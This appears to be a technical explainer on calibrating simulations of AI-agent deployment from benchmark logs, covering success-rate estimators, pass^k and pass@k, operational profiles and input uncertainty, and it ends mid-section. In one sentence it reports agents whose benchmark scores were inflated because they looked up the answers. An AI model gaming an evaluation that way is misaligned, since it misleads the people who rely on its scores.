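# Calibrating simulations of AI agent deployment from benchmark results

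## From evaluation logs to a simulated deployment

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, for instance to look up a customer's booking, change it and confirm the change. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for each task that determines whether an attempt succeeded. A company about to deploy an agent wants to know how it will do on next month's requests. One way to estimate this is to simulate the month on a computer, using success rates from the benchmark as inputs. Calibration means setting a simulation's inputs from data. Running the simulation is easy, and the main difficulty is using a few dozen recorded attempts to estimate success rates that will hold for tasks the agent has not yet seen.

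### What an evaluation log contains

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this a "trial". The run takes place inside a harness, the software that controls the model's tools, prompts and limits. When it ends, a grader marks it as a success or a failure. Some graders are ordinary programs, such as database queries, and others are language models that follow a written rubric.

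An agent's score depends on what the grader checks. A flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. Graders can also fail good solutions. On one benchmark problem about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but it failed the test as written.

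An evaluation log records a benchmark's runs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into what the agent received before it acted, the loop of steps it took, and the final submission with its grading. They also recommend logging the grader's rubric and decision, since a brittle matching rule can give sound behaviour a bad score. A simulation can work with much less: the task, the agent's configuration, success or failure, and preferably the cost. The configuration matters because an agent with a new prompt or a tighter cap on run length is statistically a different agent, and the old success rates may not carry over.

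### Ten tasks and a thousand tickets

Suppose a company has tested an agent on ten customer-service tasks, five runs each, with these results:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | routine | routine | routine | routine | routine | routine | exception | exception | exception | exception |
| Successes in 5 runs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

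The agent succeeded in 34 of 50 runs, or 68%. It succeeded in 28 of 30 runs on routine tasks (such as a change of address) and 6 of 20 on exceptions (such as a refund outside the normal window). The company plans to give the agent 1,000 tickets a week. The service manager wants to know how many of those tickets will succeed, how often a request that customers send repeatedly will succeed every time, and how much of the work people will have to review.

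The answer to the first question is 680 only if four in ten tickets are exceptions, as four in ten benchmark tasks are. Benchmark designers rarely choose tasks to match anyone's workload. Anthropic advises teams to start their capability tests with tasks the agent struggles with, which is sensible for improving an agent but moves the average well away from what a typical customer would see.

The average also doesn't show which tasks the agent fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The manager can send the tickets the first agent is likely to fail to people and leave the rest alone, but any ticket the second agent handles might need review.

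Test conditions also differ from deployment conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) asks what percentage of a travel agent's bookings would succeed over 1,000 runs if customers phrased the same request differently and outside services occasionally failed. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases where benchmark scores were too low because of missing tools or scoring bugs, and others where scores were too high because agents looked up the answers. *ReliabilityBench*'s claim that single-run scores systematically overestimate the success rate therefore seems too strong as a general rule. Kirgis and colleagues also list agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A pass-or-fail record marks such a run the same as one in which the agent merely gave up, so forecasting how many tickets succeed doesn't show how much the failures will cost.

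### From the log to the forecast

A simulation replaces the single average with a series of steps. A base-level estimator uses logged outcomes to estimate a success rate for each task. An operational profile supplies the mix of work, and workflow rules specify what happens around each attempt. The simulation then generates demands and adds up the results to produce a forecast. Validation compares that forecast with what actually happened.

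The logged outcomes need some care before anyone computes with them. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested three models on reading the official hazard statements of nine chemical substances, ten times per substance and model. They discarded 3 of the 270 calls as server errors, which was reasonable for judging the models, but a deployed service would also encounter such errors. The larger problem is that ten runs on one substance, such as acetone, provide less evidence than runs on ten different substances. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. Likewise, the fifty runs of ten tasks in the example above provide much less evidence than fifty customers would.

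The base-level estimator is the rule that turns these outcomes into a success rate p for each task, which is the probability that a single run of that task succeeds. The simplest rule uses the observed fraction, which gives 0.6 for task 7 and zero for task 10. Other rules pull extreme values like that zero towards the average of similar tasks, and the choice of rule can change the forecast. Whichever rule is used, someone should check task 10. Anthropic reports that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many runs (its example is a hundred), the task is usually broken. Five failures are much weaker evidence of that, but reading the log takes little effort.

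The next component is the operational profile, the share of each kind of task that the deployed system receives. The idea comes from software reliability engineering and is usually credited to John Musa's 1993 article *Operational Profiles in Software Reliability Engineering*. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traced it to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues, and said its original purpose was to make tests realistic enough for measured reliability to reflect real use. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, his article for the testing site StickyMinds, gives the example of a call-forwarding service adapted from an AT&T project. Fax calls made up 17% of operations, so they received 85 of the 500 test cases. Musa thought the shares were usually not hard to find, because the business side of a company tends to have usage data that the engineers don't know about.

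An inaccurate operational profile can make reliability predictions wrong. The Bell Labs paper *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) reports that a large system's reliability in beta testing differed from the expected figure, and attributes this to a difference in operational profile.

Where a log of past demands exists, Tunctürk and colleagues turn it into a range instead of a single share. If $m$ of $M$ logged demands are of a given kind, and $s$ is the weight the analyst gives to prior ignorance, the expected share lies between

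$$\frac{m}{s+M} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{s+M}.$$

With 50 refund requests among 200 past tickets and $s = 2$, the estimated share of refund requests ranges from 24.8% to 25.7%. The range is narrow because it covers only the choice of prior and leaves out sampling variation in the 200 tickets. The paper's case study uses an assumed profile (20% of substances with a single hazard statement, 80% with several) rather than an estimated one. The paper also notes that nobody can tell which group a substance belongs to without first looking up the answer. A company that sorts tickets into routine and exceptional has the same problem if the exception only becomes apparent halfway through the conversation.

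Workflow rules describe what surrounds the agent. A company might allow one retry after a failed attempt, or send every large refund to a person. If attempts are independent, one retry raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.75 for a task with p = 0.5, but has no effect for a task with p = 0. The retry also depends on detecting the first failure, and the benchmark's grader, which had access to the right answer, is not available in deployment. Human reviewers make mistakes too. Tunctürk and colleagues would give a human reviewer a failure probability like that of any other component, although they did not evaluate such a set-up.

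With these pieces in place, simulating a single ticket is short work:

1. Draw the kind of ticket, routine or exception, according to the operational profile.
2. Draw one of the benchmark tasks of that kind and look up its estimated p.
3. Draw a success with probability p, and otherwise a failure.
4. Apply the workflow rules, which may call for another draw or pass the ticket to a reviewer.
5. Record the result, including any time a reviewer spent.

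A simulated week consists of a thousand tickets. The forecast is the spread of results across many simulated weeks, and it is too narrow if the simulation treats the estimated rates as exact. Step 2 implicitly assumes that the benchmark tasks of each kind are representative of all tickets of that kind, so four exceptions have to represent every exception that customers will think of.

### Reliability over the next N demands

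The same simulation can yield several kinds of forecast, and "reliability" has a precise meaning among them. The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. Software that answers requests has no natural clock, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, count tasks instead of hours. Reliability is then the probability of failure-free operation over N future demands under a stated operational profile π:

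$$R(N,\pi) = \Pr(\text{all of } x_1, \dots, x_N \text{ succeed}), \quad \text{each } x_t \text{ an independent draw from } \pi.$$

If kind k makes up a share $w_k$ of the demands and the agent succeeds on it at rate $\theta_k$, the overall success rate is $\theta = \sum_k w_k\theta_k$. Because the draws are independent, $R(N,\pi) = \theta^N$, which falls quickly as $N$ grows. An agent that succeeds on 99% of demands has about a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure. In the hazard-statement study, the pessimistic estimate of the best single model's failure rate was 3.6%. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that at this rate, the chance of an unbroken series of successes drops below one half after 19 demands.

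The manager's question about repeated requests requires a different measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed. At 75% per run, three runs in a row succeed about 42% of the time. (Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, is about 98% for the same agent with three runs.) Pass^k must be calculated from the separate rates in the log, because agents with the same overall average can have different values of pass^k. Suppose an agent always succeeds at one task and never at another, and both tasks are equally common. Its success rate is 50% and its reliability over two random demands is 25%, but its average pass^2 is 50%, because both runs of the first task always succeed. A second agent that succeeds half the time on each task has the same success rate and the same reliability over N demands, but its pass^2 is only 25%.

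The formula for R assumes that demands are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend this assumption for a model that starts each task in a fresh session, but their method does not cover workflows in which memory or tool use links one task to the next. Quite a lot of agent work is linked in this way. If an agent garbles a customer's record on Monday, the same customer's ticket on Tuesday starts from a worse position, and a simulation that draws each outcome independently will not reproduce that effect.

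### Calibration, validation and stated confidence

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines calibration as adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with a referent, meaning data or knowledge to compare the results with. Empirical validation is a separate step that determines how accurately the working simulation represents the real world for its intended uses. The intended use matters because a simulation could be good enough for deciding how many reviewers to hire but useless for promising an important client a month without errors.

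Calibration and validation need different data. In NAFEMS's *Model Calibration and Model Validation* (2023), an interview from an association for engineering simulation, the consultant William Oberkampf says that people who test a model on the data they tuned it with are fooling themselves, because the model will look better than it is. He also says that engineers may tune the stiffness of a bolted joint, because it exists only while the structure is together, but should not tune the stiffness of the metal, which they can measure separately.

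It seems better to measure an agent's success rate on a benchmark task directly than to adjust it to fit live results, since the company can always run the task again. If the first live week comes in below the forecast, lowering the task success rates would make the simulation match that week's total, but it would be the wrong fix if the real cause was a larger share of exceptions. Comparing the forecast with the live results separately for routine tickets and exceptions would give a better chance of catching the mistake.

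Validating a simulation requires outcomes from real use, not just a check of its arithmetic. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models an agent's run as a chain of steps with fixed probabilities, compares an exact formula for eventual success with simulation on 500 random chains at each of five sizes, using 100,000 simulated runs per chain. The paper states that such simulations do not by themselves validate anything about unseen operational data. No published study appears to have turned benchmark success rates into a forecast of deployed task success that was then checked against real outcomes.

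The same literature uses the word "calibration" in two other ways. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses "simulation calibration" to refer to whether simulated users and environments behave like real ones. Much more often, "calibration" refers to an agent's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues explain that when an agent reports 80% confidence, it should succeed about 80% of the time. This could be useful inside the workflow, for example in choosing which tickets go to a reviewer. But an agent might judge its own chances perfectly on every ticket while the simulated week was badly off because the company had guessed the share of exceptions wrong.

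## Estimating a task's success rate from a few runs

In the example log, the agent passed task 1 in all five runs and task 10 in none. Few people would conclude that it can never fail the first or pass the second, but a simulation that uses the observed fractions assumes both. Most of the alternatives are versions of one formula. If a task has $y$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimated success rate is

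$$\hat p = \frac{y + \nu\mu}{n + \nu},$$

where $\mu$ is a starting guess at the rate and $\nu$ is the number of runs that the guess counts for. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives the raw proportion, $y/n$. As $\nu$ grows, every task's estimate moves towards $\mu$, and if $\mu$ is the success rate over all runs, the limit is the pooled average. The estimators in between differ in where $\mu$ and $\nu$ come from. These are their results for the example:

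| Estimator | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Average of the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Raw proportion | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Laplace | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Jeffreys | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Beta-binomial, all tasks together | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Beta-binomial, each kind separately | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

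All of these estimation methods assume that runs of the same task are independent and have the same chance of success. That assumption fails if, for example, someone changed the prompt halfway through the logged runs.

### The two extremes

The pooled average uses every run in a small log, and it would be the right estimate if the tasks' results differed only by luck, but in the example they almost certainly differ for other reasons too. An agent with a 68% chance of success on every task would fail all five runs of a task only about once in 300 tasks, and the log contains such a task among only ten. The pooled average also depends on how many times the company ran each task. If it had run the hard tasks twenty times each to study the failures, the pooled average would be lower even though the agent was the same. Averaging the ten tasks' observed success rates avoids this problem.

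The raw proportion makes no assumption about how tasks are related, and it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test approaches the true rate. With five runs, though, it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on a task will pass all five runs about a third of the time. Some of the four tasks with perfect records could easily have a true rate like this, and a simulation that gives them a rate of 1 will never show the agent failing them.

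### Adding imaginary runs

For a task with $y$ successes in $n$ runs, Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving an estimate of $(y+1)/(n+2)$. Jeffreys's rule adds half of each, giving $(y+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. Each rule starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the success rate before any runs, and gives the mean of the posterior, the distribution after updating on the runs. Laplace's prior makes all rates between 0 and 1 equally likely, while Jeffreys's puts more weight near 0 and 1. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses Jeffreys's prior to sort training tasks by difficulty, so that a task with no successes or no failures still has some probability of a less extreme rate.

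Whether the imaginary runs help depends on the true rate. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) compares the expected squared errors of the raw proportion and a posterior mean. For Laplace's rule they are

$$\text{raw: } \frac{p(1-p)}{n}, \qquad \text{Laplace: } \frac{n\,p(1-p) + (1-2p)^2}{(n+2)^2}.$$

With five runs, Laplace's rule has a smaller expected squared error than the raw proportion when $p$ is between about 0.13 and 0.87, but at $p = 0.98$ its error is about five times as large. This is a problem because a company would only want to deploy an agent if its success rates on most routine tasks were that high.

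Averaging across tasks doesn't remove the error either. Laplace's rule lowers the average of the ten tasks from 0.68 to 0.63, because it pulls every estimate towards one half. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proves that this doesn't affect rankings when all agents have the same number of runs. Ranking them by the posterior mean under a uniform prior gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy, because the posterior mean is a rescaled version of the average. A deployment forecast also depends on the success rates themselves, so here the rescaling introduces an error of five percentage points.

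A prior can also come from real runs. Hariri and colleagues suggest using results from an older version of a model when testing a new one. Their formula gives each old run the same weight as a new run, which seems reasonable after a minor update. But if the update repaired a broken refund tool, five old failures would count as much as five new successes, and the estimate would be too low.

### Letting the other tasks set the prior

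The beta-binomial model estimates the prior from the log. It assumes that the tasks' success rates come from a Beta distribution, which is defined between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The distribution's mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is $\mu$ in the formula above, and $\alpha+\beta$ is $\nu$.

The Beta distribution can be fitted from the mean success rate, 0.68, and the mean of the squared rates. Squaring the raw proportions would overstate the second mean, because chance makes them more spread out than the true rates. For a task with $y$ successes in $n$ runs, an unbiased estimate of the squared rate is the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded, $y(y-1)/(n(n-1))$. With five runs per task, this share is 1 for five successes, 0.6 for four, 0.3 for three, 0.1 for two and zero otherwise. It averages 0.56 over the ten tasks, so the variance between tasks is $0.56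 - 0.68^2 = 0.0976$. A Beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and $\nu = \alpha + \beta$ has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/(\nu+1)$, which gives $\nu = 1.23$, $\alpha = 0.84$ and $\beta = 0.39$.

So the evidence from the other tasks counts for little more than one run. This is because the tasks differ so much that knowing the average says little about any one of them. A task with five successes in five runs gets an estimate of

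$$\frac{5 + 0.84}{5 + 1.23} = 0.94.$$

This pull towards the average is called shrinkage, and it is stronger for tasks with fewer runs. For a task with a single run, more than half of the estimate would come from the average. When tasks have different numbers of runs, analysts usually fit the prior by maximum likelihood instead of matching two averages. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this for 57 problems, choosing the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the logged successes most probable.

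The estimates depend heavily on which tasks share a prior. Suppose the company fits routine tasks and exceptions separately. The estimated variance between the six routine tasks is slightly below zero, so their results vary no more than expected by chance. This suggests that all six have the same success rate, 0.93, including the two that failed once. The four exceptions have a mean of 0.30 and an estimated variance of 0.01, which gives $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 14$. This prior has the weight of twenty runs, and it lowers the estimate for task 7 (three successes in five) from 0.62 to 0.36. If the company sends tasks with an estimated success rate below 0.5 to people, the grouping determines whether a person or the agent handles task 7.

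It's not obvious which of the two estimates is better. Sorting the tasks by kind is sensible if the kinds were fixed before anyone saw the results, but a variance estimated from four tasks is very unreliable, and so is a variance of exactly zero for the routine tasks. Hierarchical Bayes treats $\mu$ and $\nu$ as unknown too. It gives each a prior and averages over all the values compatible with the log, so the analyst doesn't have to settle on a single strength of shrinkage from a small group of tasks. The analyst does have to choose those further priors, and with four tasks the choice will matter. The method also can't correct a bad grouping. If one "exception" is a broken task that no agent could pass, its failures will lower the estimates for the other three.

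### The same request five times

The estimators disagree much more about pass^k, the service manager's measure for repeated requests, than about the average success rate:

| Estimator | pass^5 | pass^10 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average, raised to the power | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.997 |
| Raw proportions, raised to the power | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Unbiased | 0.40 | none exists | 0.90 |
| Beta-binomial, all tasks together | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

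The pooled figure of 0.15 is $0.68^5$, the chance that five separate requests drawn at random from the benchmark would all succeed. It underestimates the chance that a single randomly drawn request, sent five times, would succeed every time, because the easy tasks keep succeeding.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks that involved fixing reported software bugs. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all of five attempts at a task only 0.5% of the time, but the measured rate (pass^5) was 15.5%. It would also have succeeded at least once in five attempts 88% of the time, but the measured rate (pass@5) was 52.9%. A simulation that applied the average success rate to every task would therefore greatly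 overstate both the risk of failure across repeated requests and the benefit of retries.

Using each task's own raw proportion of successes fixes most of this but introduces another bias. The curve for pass^k, $p^k$, bends upwards, so lucky results raise the estimate by more than unlucky results lower it. For example, a task with a true success rate of 0.8 has a pass^5 of $0.8^5 = 0.33$, but the fifth power of the raw proportion averages 0.48 over many repetitions of a five-run test. For pass@k the bias is downwards, because $1-(1-p)^k$ bends the other way. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows this downward bias in simulations.

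Counting subsets of runs removes the bias. Suppose a task has $y$ successes in $n$ runs, and $k$ is no larger than $n$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the runs, and in $\binom{y}{k}$ of these picks every run was a success. Any particular pick has probability $p^k$ of containing only successes, so the expected number of such picks is $\binom{n}{k}p^k$. Dividing by the number of picks gives an estimator whose expected value is exactly $p^k$:

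$$\widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \frac{\binom{y}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The same argument applied to failures shows that $\binom{n-y}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ has expected value $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-y}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Averaging either formula over the tasks gives the benchmark's score. In the example, with $k = n = 5$, the formula for pass^5 gives 1 for the four tasks that never failed and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.40.

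*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that pass@k has no unbiased estimator when there are fewer than $k$ runs. The same is true of pass^k, because the expected value of any estimator based on $n$ runs is a polynomial in the success rate $p$ of degree at most $n$, while $p^k$ and $(1-p)^k$ both have degree $k$. The company therefore can't get an unbiased estimate of pass^10 from five runs.

When k is close to n, the unbiased formula heavily penalizes even one failure, so a task with four successes in five runs gets a pass^5 estimate of zero. This may be why some benchmarks report the biased version. Li and colleagues ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and report a pass^20 of 17.60% for the model Kimi-K3. With 20 runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. But 89 tasks out of 507 would be 17.55% and 90 would be 17.75%, so 17.60% can't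 be such a share. It comes from raising each task's proportion of successes to the twentieth power, which gives a task with 19 successes 36% of the credit of a task with 20. It is therefore worth checking which formula produced a published pass^k figure before using it.

The beta-binomial model can go beyond the number of runs, because the average of $p^k$ under a Beta distribution has a closed form:

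$$\text{pass\^{}}k = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\alpha+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

For $k=5$ the five factors are 0.68, 0.82, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.92, and their product is 0.41. Fitting routine tasks and exceptions separately gives 0.43, so the grouping matters little here, although it mattered a lot for task 7. Raising the shrunken rates themselves to the fifth power, instead of averaging the powers, gives 0.36, which is too low because each shrunken rate is already an average over the possible values of the true rate.

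Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested these estimators on real data with 80 recorded runs per task. They gave each method only a few of the runs and compared its estimate with the unbiased estimate from all 80. With five runs per task and k = 60, a fitted Beta model had an average error of 4.8 percentage points on one collection of 30-question mathematics contests, compared with 12.9 for raw proportions. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the errors were 1.4 and 13.7. These figures average the errors for pass^60 and for a summary of pass@k over all k up to 60. Their method could combine up to four Beta distributions, but a standard model selection criterion chose a single one in 95% of the fits, so this was mostly a test of the plain beta-binomial.

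When k was no larger than the number of runs, the unbiased estimator had the lowest error in every comparison, and on the mathematics collections even the raw proportions had lower error than the fitted model. Tironi and colleagues recommend the unbiased formula when there are at least k runs and the fitted model when there are fewer. The data are questions with short answers, not long tasks with tools, so the same margins may not hold for agents, although the arithmetic of the bias is the same.

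### Tasks that have never failed

For an expensive error, such as refunding the wrong customer, the manager may care less about the average than about whether the failure rate is below, say, 1%. Five clean runs are nowhere near enough to establish this. If the true failure rate is $q$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which that probability drops to 5%:

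$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It is accurate for large n but too high for small n. For five runs, it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%. A hundred runs without a failure lower the bound to about 3%. It takes 299 such runs to show that a task fails less than 1% of the time. By symmetry, task 10 could have a success rate of up to 45% despite failing all five runs.

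The company can pool runs from several tasks if it chose the group before seeing the results. Here that group is the routine tasks, which had two failures in 30 runs. Pooling only the four tasks with perfect records would give 20 runs without a failure and a bound of 14%, but that bound would be invalid because the company would have picked those tasks after seeing that they had no failures.

A large population can also contain many errors even when a sample from it has none. Li and colleagues used language models to check whether simulated customers stuck to the facts they had been given. Two people then reviewed 60 of the 18,106 replies that the models had approved, and both agreed with all 60 approvals. The reported 95% interval for agreement still goes down to 94%, slightly lower than the 3/n rule would give, because the interval is two-sided. A 5% error rate, which is within that interval,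 would mean about 900 mistakes among the approved replies.

A prior doesn't solve this problem. Task 1 succeeded in all five runs, and the chance that it will also succeed in the next five, found by averaging $p^5$ over the posterior, is 0.55 with Laplace's prior, 0.72 with Jeffreys's and 0.78 with the beta-binomial prior fitted to all ten tasks. The data on task 1 are the same each time, so the estimates differ because the priors make different assumptions about how many tasks have success rates very close to 1. Tironi and colleagues show that the part of the Beta curve near 1 determines how fast pass^k falls when k is large, and five runs per task provide very little information about that part. Measuring rare failures requires more runs, preferably concentrated on the tasks where a failure would do the most harm.

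### Using a whole set of priors

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues address this sensitivity with HIP-LLM, a hierarchical Bayesian model that repeats the calculation for many priors and reports the range of answers. In a simple version of this approach, allowing any Beta prior with both parameters between 1 and 3 gives estimates from 0.67 to 0.89 for a task with five successes in five runs. The range covers only the priors in the chosen set, and the fitted beta-binomial estimate of 0.94 falls outside it.

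The full model works with groups of tasks instead of single tasks. It draws the success rates of related groups, such as two kinds of programming problem, from a shared Beta distribution with an unknown mean and strength. It treats unrelated domains, such as programming and reading comprehension, independently. The mean and strength have their own priors, and the analyst gives the parameters of those priors as ranges. The model then weights the groups by the operational profile.

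An expert's opinion is difficult to translate accurately into such ranges. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor believes that reliability is between 0.8 and 0.9. The paper represents this belief with Beta priors whose first parameter is between 8 and 18 and whose second is between 2 and 4. Those ranges also allow the combination of 8 and 4, which has a mean of 0.67, so the set of priors is wider than the assessor's opinion.

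Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrate the method on four models, using two programming and two reading benchmarks, but don't use this data to test its accuracy against the alternatives. Their most useful result is that the operational profile can strongly affect a model's overall success rate. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other, so its overall rate on reading tasks falls from about 87% to 59% as the share of the harder benchmark rises from 10% to 90%. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate by only about five points. This part of the paper has at least one inconsistency. Claude Haiku 3.5 ranks first on the harder reading benchmark in the accuracy table but last in the description of the fitted distributions.

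The comparison with other estimators used synthetic data, for which the true success rate was known to be 58.6%. With between 100 and 1,000 simulated tasks in each of four groups and the correct operational profile, the errors in percentage points were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Beta-binomial, uniform prior | 0.78 |
| Beta-binomial, prior centred on the true rates | 0.64 |
| HiBayES, an earlier hierarchical model | 1.10 |
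| HIP-LLM | 0.44 to 1.22 |

These differences are small compared with the 90% interval for the simplest method, which is almost six points wide, so another simulated data set might well produce a different order. The results are not evidence that HIP-LLM is more accurate than a beta-binomial model with a uniform prior. Replacing the correct profile with the benchmark's own mix raised the simplest method's error from 0.78 to 1.27 points, a larger change than switching to either of the other single-prior methods caused.

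Some of the published results for HIP-LLM with ten times as much data can't be right. Under the correct profile, its estimates of the median lie between 57.8% and 58.0%, but its 90% interval starts at 58.3%, and a median can't be below the 5th percentile of the same distribution. HIP-LLM has therefore not been shown to improve accuracy. The case for using it is that it makes the choice of prior transparent, which is valuable when data are scarce.

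### Borrowing from other agents

All the estimators so far use one agent's log. If other agents have attempted the same tasks, their results say something about how hard each task is. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, use this information. The simplest one, the Rasch model, gives each agent $i$ an ability $A_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $D_j$:

$$\Pr(\text{agent } i \text{ succeeds at task } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A_i - D_j)}}.$$

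An agent has a 50% chance of passing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 12% chance when the difficulty is two units higher. In the example, task 10 has no successes. If several weaker agents had passed it, the model would estimate a difficulty low enough to raise this agent's estimated success rate. If every agent had failed it every time, the data would set no upper limit on its difficulty.

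The model assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for every agent. An agent that lacks the tool for issuing refunds will fail refund tasks that weaker agents find easy, and the model will overestimate its chances on them. More flexible versions add parameters for each task. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses four: difficulty, how sharply the task separates strong from weak agents, and the minimum and maximum chances of success. But agent benchmarks usually have many tasks and few agents, the reverse of a school exam. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning from Jiang and colleagues that 30 test takers are too few to recover the task parameters well. It follows their advice to simulate data from the fitted model and check whether refitting recovers the same values.

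When every agent has attempted every task equally often, the model adds little to the plain success rates. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 250 security tasks with four runs each, reports that the fitted abilities rank the agents in the same order as their success rates. The model does put agents and tasks on a common scale. On that scale, 66 tasks are above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that it has less than a 50% chance of solving each one.

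The advantage is clearer when some tasks are missing from the log. Duan and colleagues estimated agents' total scores on four sets of software-repair tasks after running only 10% of the tasks, with an average error of 4.1 percentage points. Their method also uses summaries of how earlier agents approached each task. Estimates for single tasks could be much further off than those for the total score.

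A task that no agent has tried has no measured difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict the difficulty from the task's description, reference solution, tests and surrounding code. They also split an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the harness, so that they can predict how a new combination of the two will perform. On all four coding benchmarks they tried, their predictions for unseen tasks beat a baseline that gives every new task the agent's average success rate.

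Their main measure of success was AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A simulation also needs the predicted chances themselves to be accurate, because halving them all would leave the AUC unchanged but halve the forecast of successful tickets. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.937 for a Rasch model, but measures it on the same results used to fit the model, so this figure is even weaker evidence about new tasks. Before using such predictions as inputs, the company should group held-out tasks by predicted rate and check that those with a predicted rate of 70% succeed about 70% of the time.

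### Choosing for the simulation

Simple proportions are hard to improve on for estimating how many tickets succeed in a week. If exceptions make up one ticket in ten, the raw rates give $0.9 \times 0.933 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.87$, or 870 successes in a thousand tickets. Fitting the beta-binomial separately to routine tasks and exceptions gives the same total, because with equal numbers of runs it leaves each group's average unchanged. Fitting all ten tasks together gives about 830, since it pulls the estimates for routine tasks and exceptions towards each other. Laplace's rule gives 764, over a hundred fewer successes a week than the raw rates.

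That changes when the workflow rules include a retry. A ticket with one retry succeeds with probability pass@2 (assuming that the company notices every failure), so the bias described above enters the simulation even if nobody set out to estimate pass@k. For the four exceptions, drawing both attempts from the raw proportions gives a success rate of 46%, while the unbiased formula and the separately fitted beta-binomial both give 50%. The gap grows if the rules allow more retries. With retries, it is better to draw a task's success rate from its posterior once per ticket and use that rate for every attempt at the ticket.

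Tickets that match none of the benchmark tasks also need new success rates, which the simulation can draw from the Beta distribution fitted to the four logged exceptions instead of picking one of those exceptions. A simulated customer may then ask for something easier or harder than anything in the log. The shape of that distribution is still a guess based on four tasks. Rerunning those tasks would give more precise rates for them, but the company would have to write more exceptions to learn how much they vary.

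## How uncertainty in the estimates passes into the forecast

If four in ten tickets are exceptions, the raw success rates give a forecast of 680 successes in a thousand tickets. In a simulation that treats 0.68 as exact, nearly every week has between 650 and 710 successes. That range is much too narrow, because the 0.68 comes from ten tasks, and a different ten could easily have given 0.55 or 0.8.

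Operations researchers call this input uncertainty. Corlu, Akcay and Xie (2020) warn in *Stochastic simulation under input uncertainty* that ignoring it often leads to poor estimates, especially when the inputs are based on little data. It can also be the largest part of a forecast's uncertainty. *Introductory Tutorial*, a guide to optimizing simulations with uncertain inputs, describes a General Motors market model that estimated consumers' preferences from a survey. Those estimates were the most significant source of uncertainty in the predicted market share.

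### The two loops

The usual remedy is to run the simulation many times with different plausible inputs. Song, Nelson and Pegden (2014), in *Advanced Tutorial*, set this out as one loop inside another. For the ten tasks, the procedure could be:

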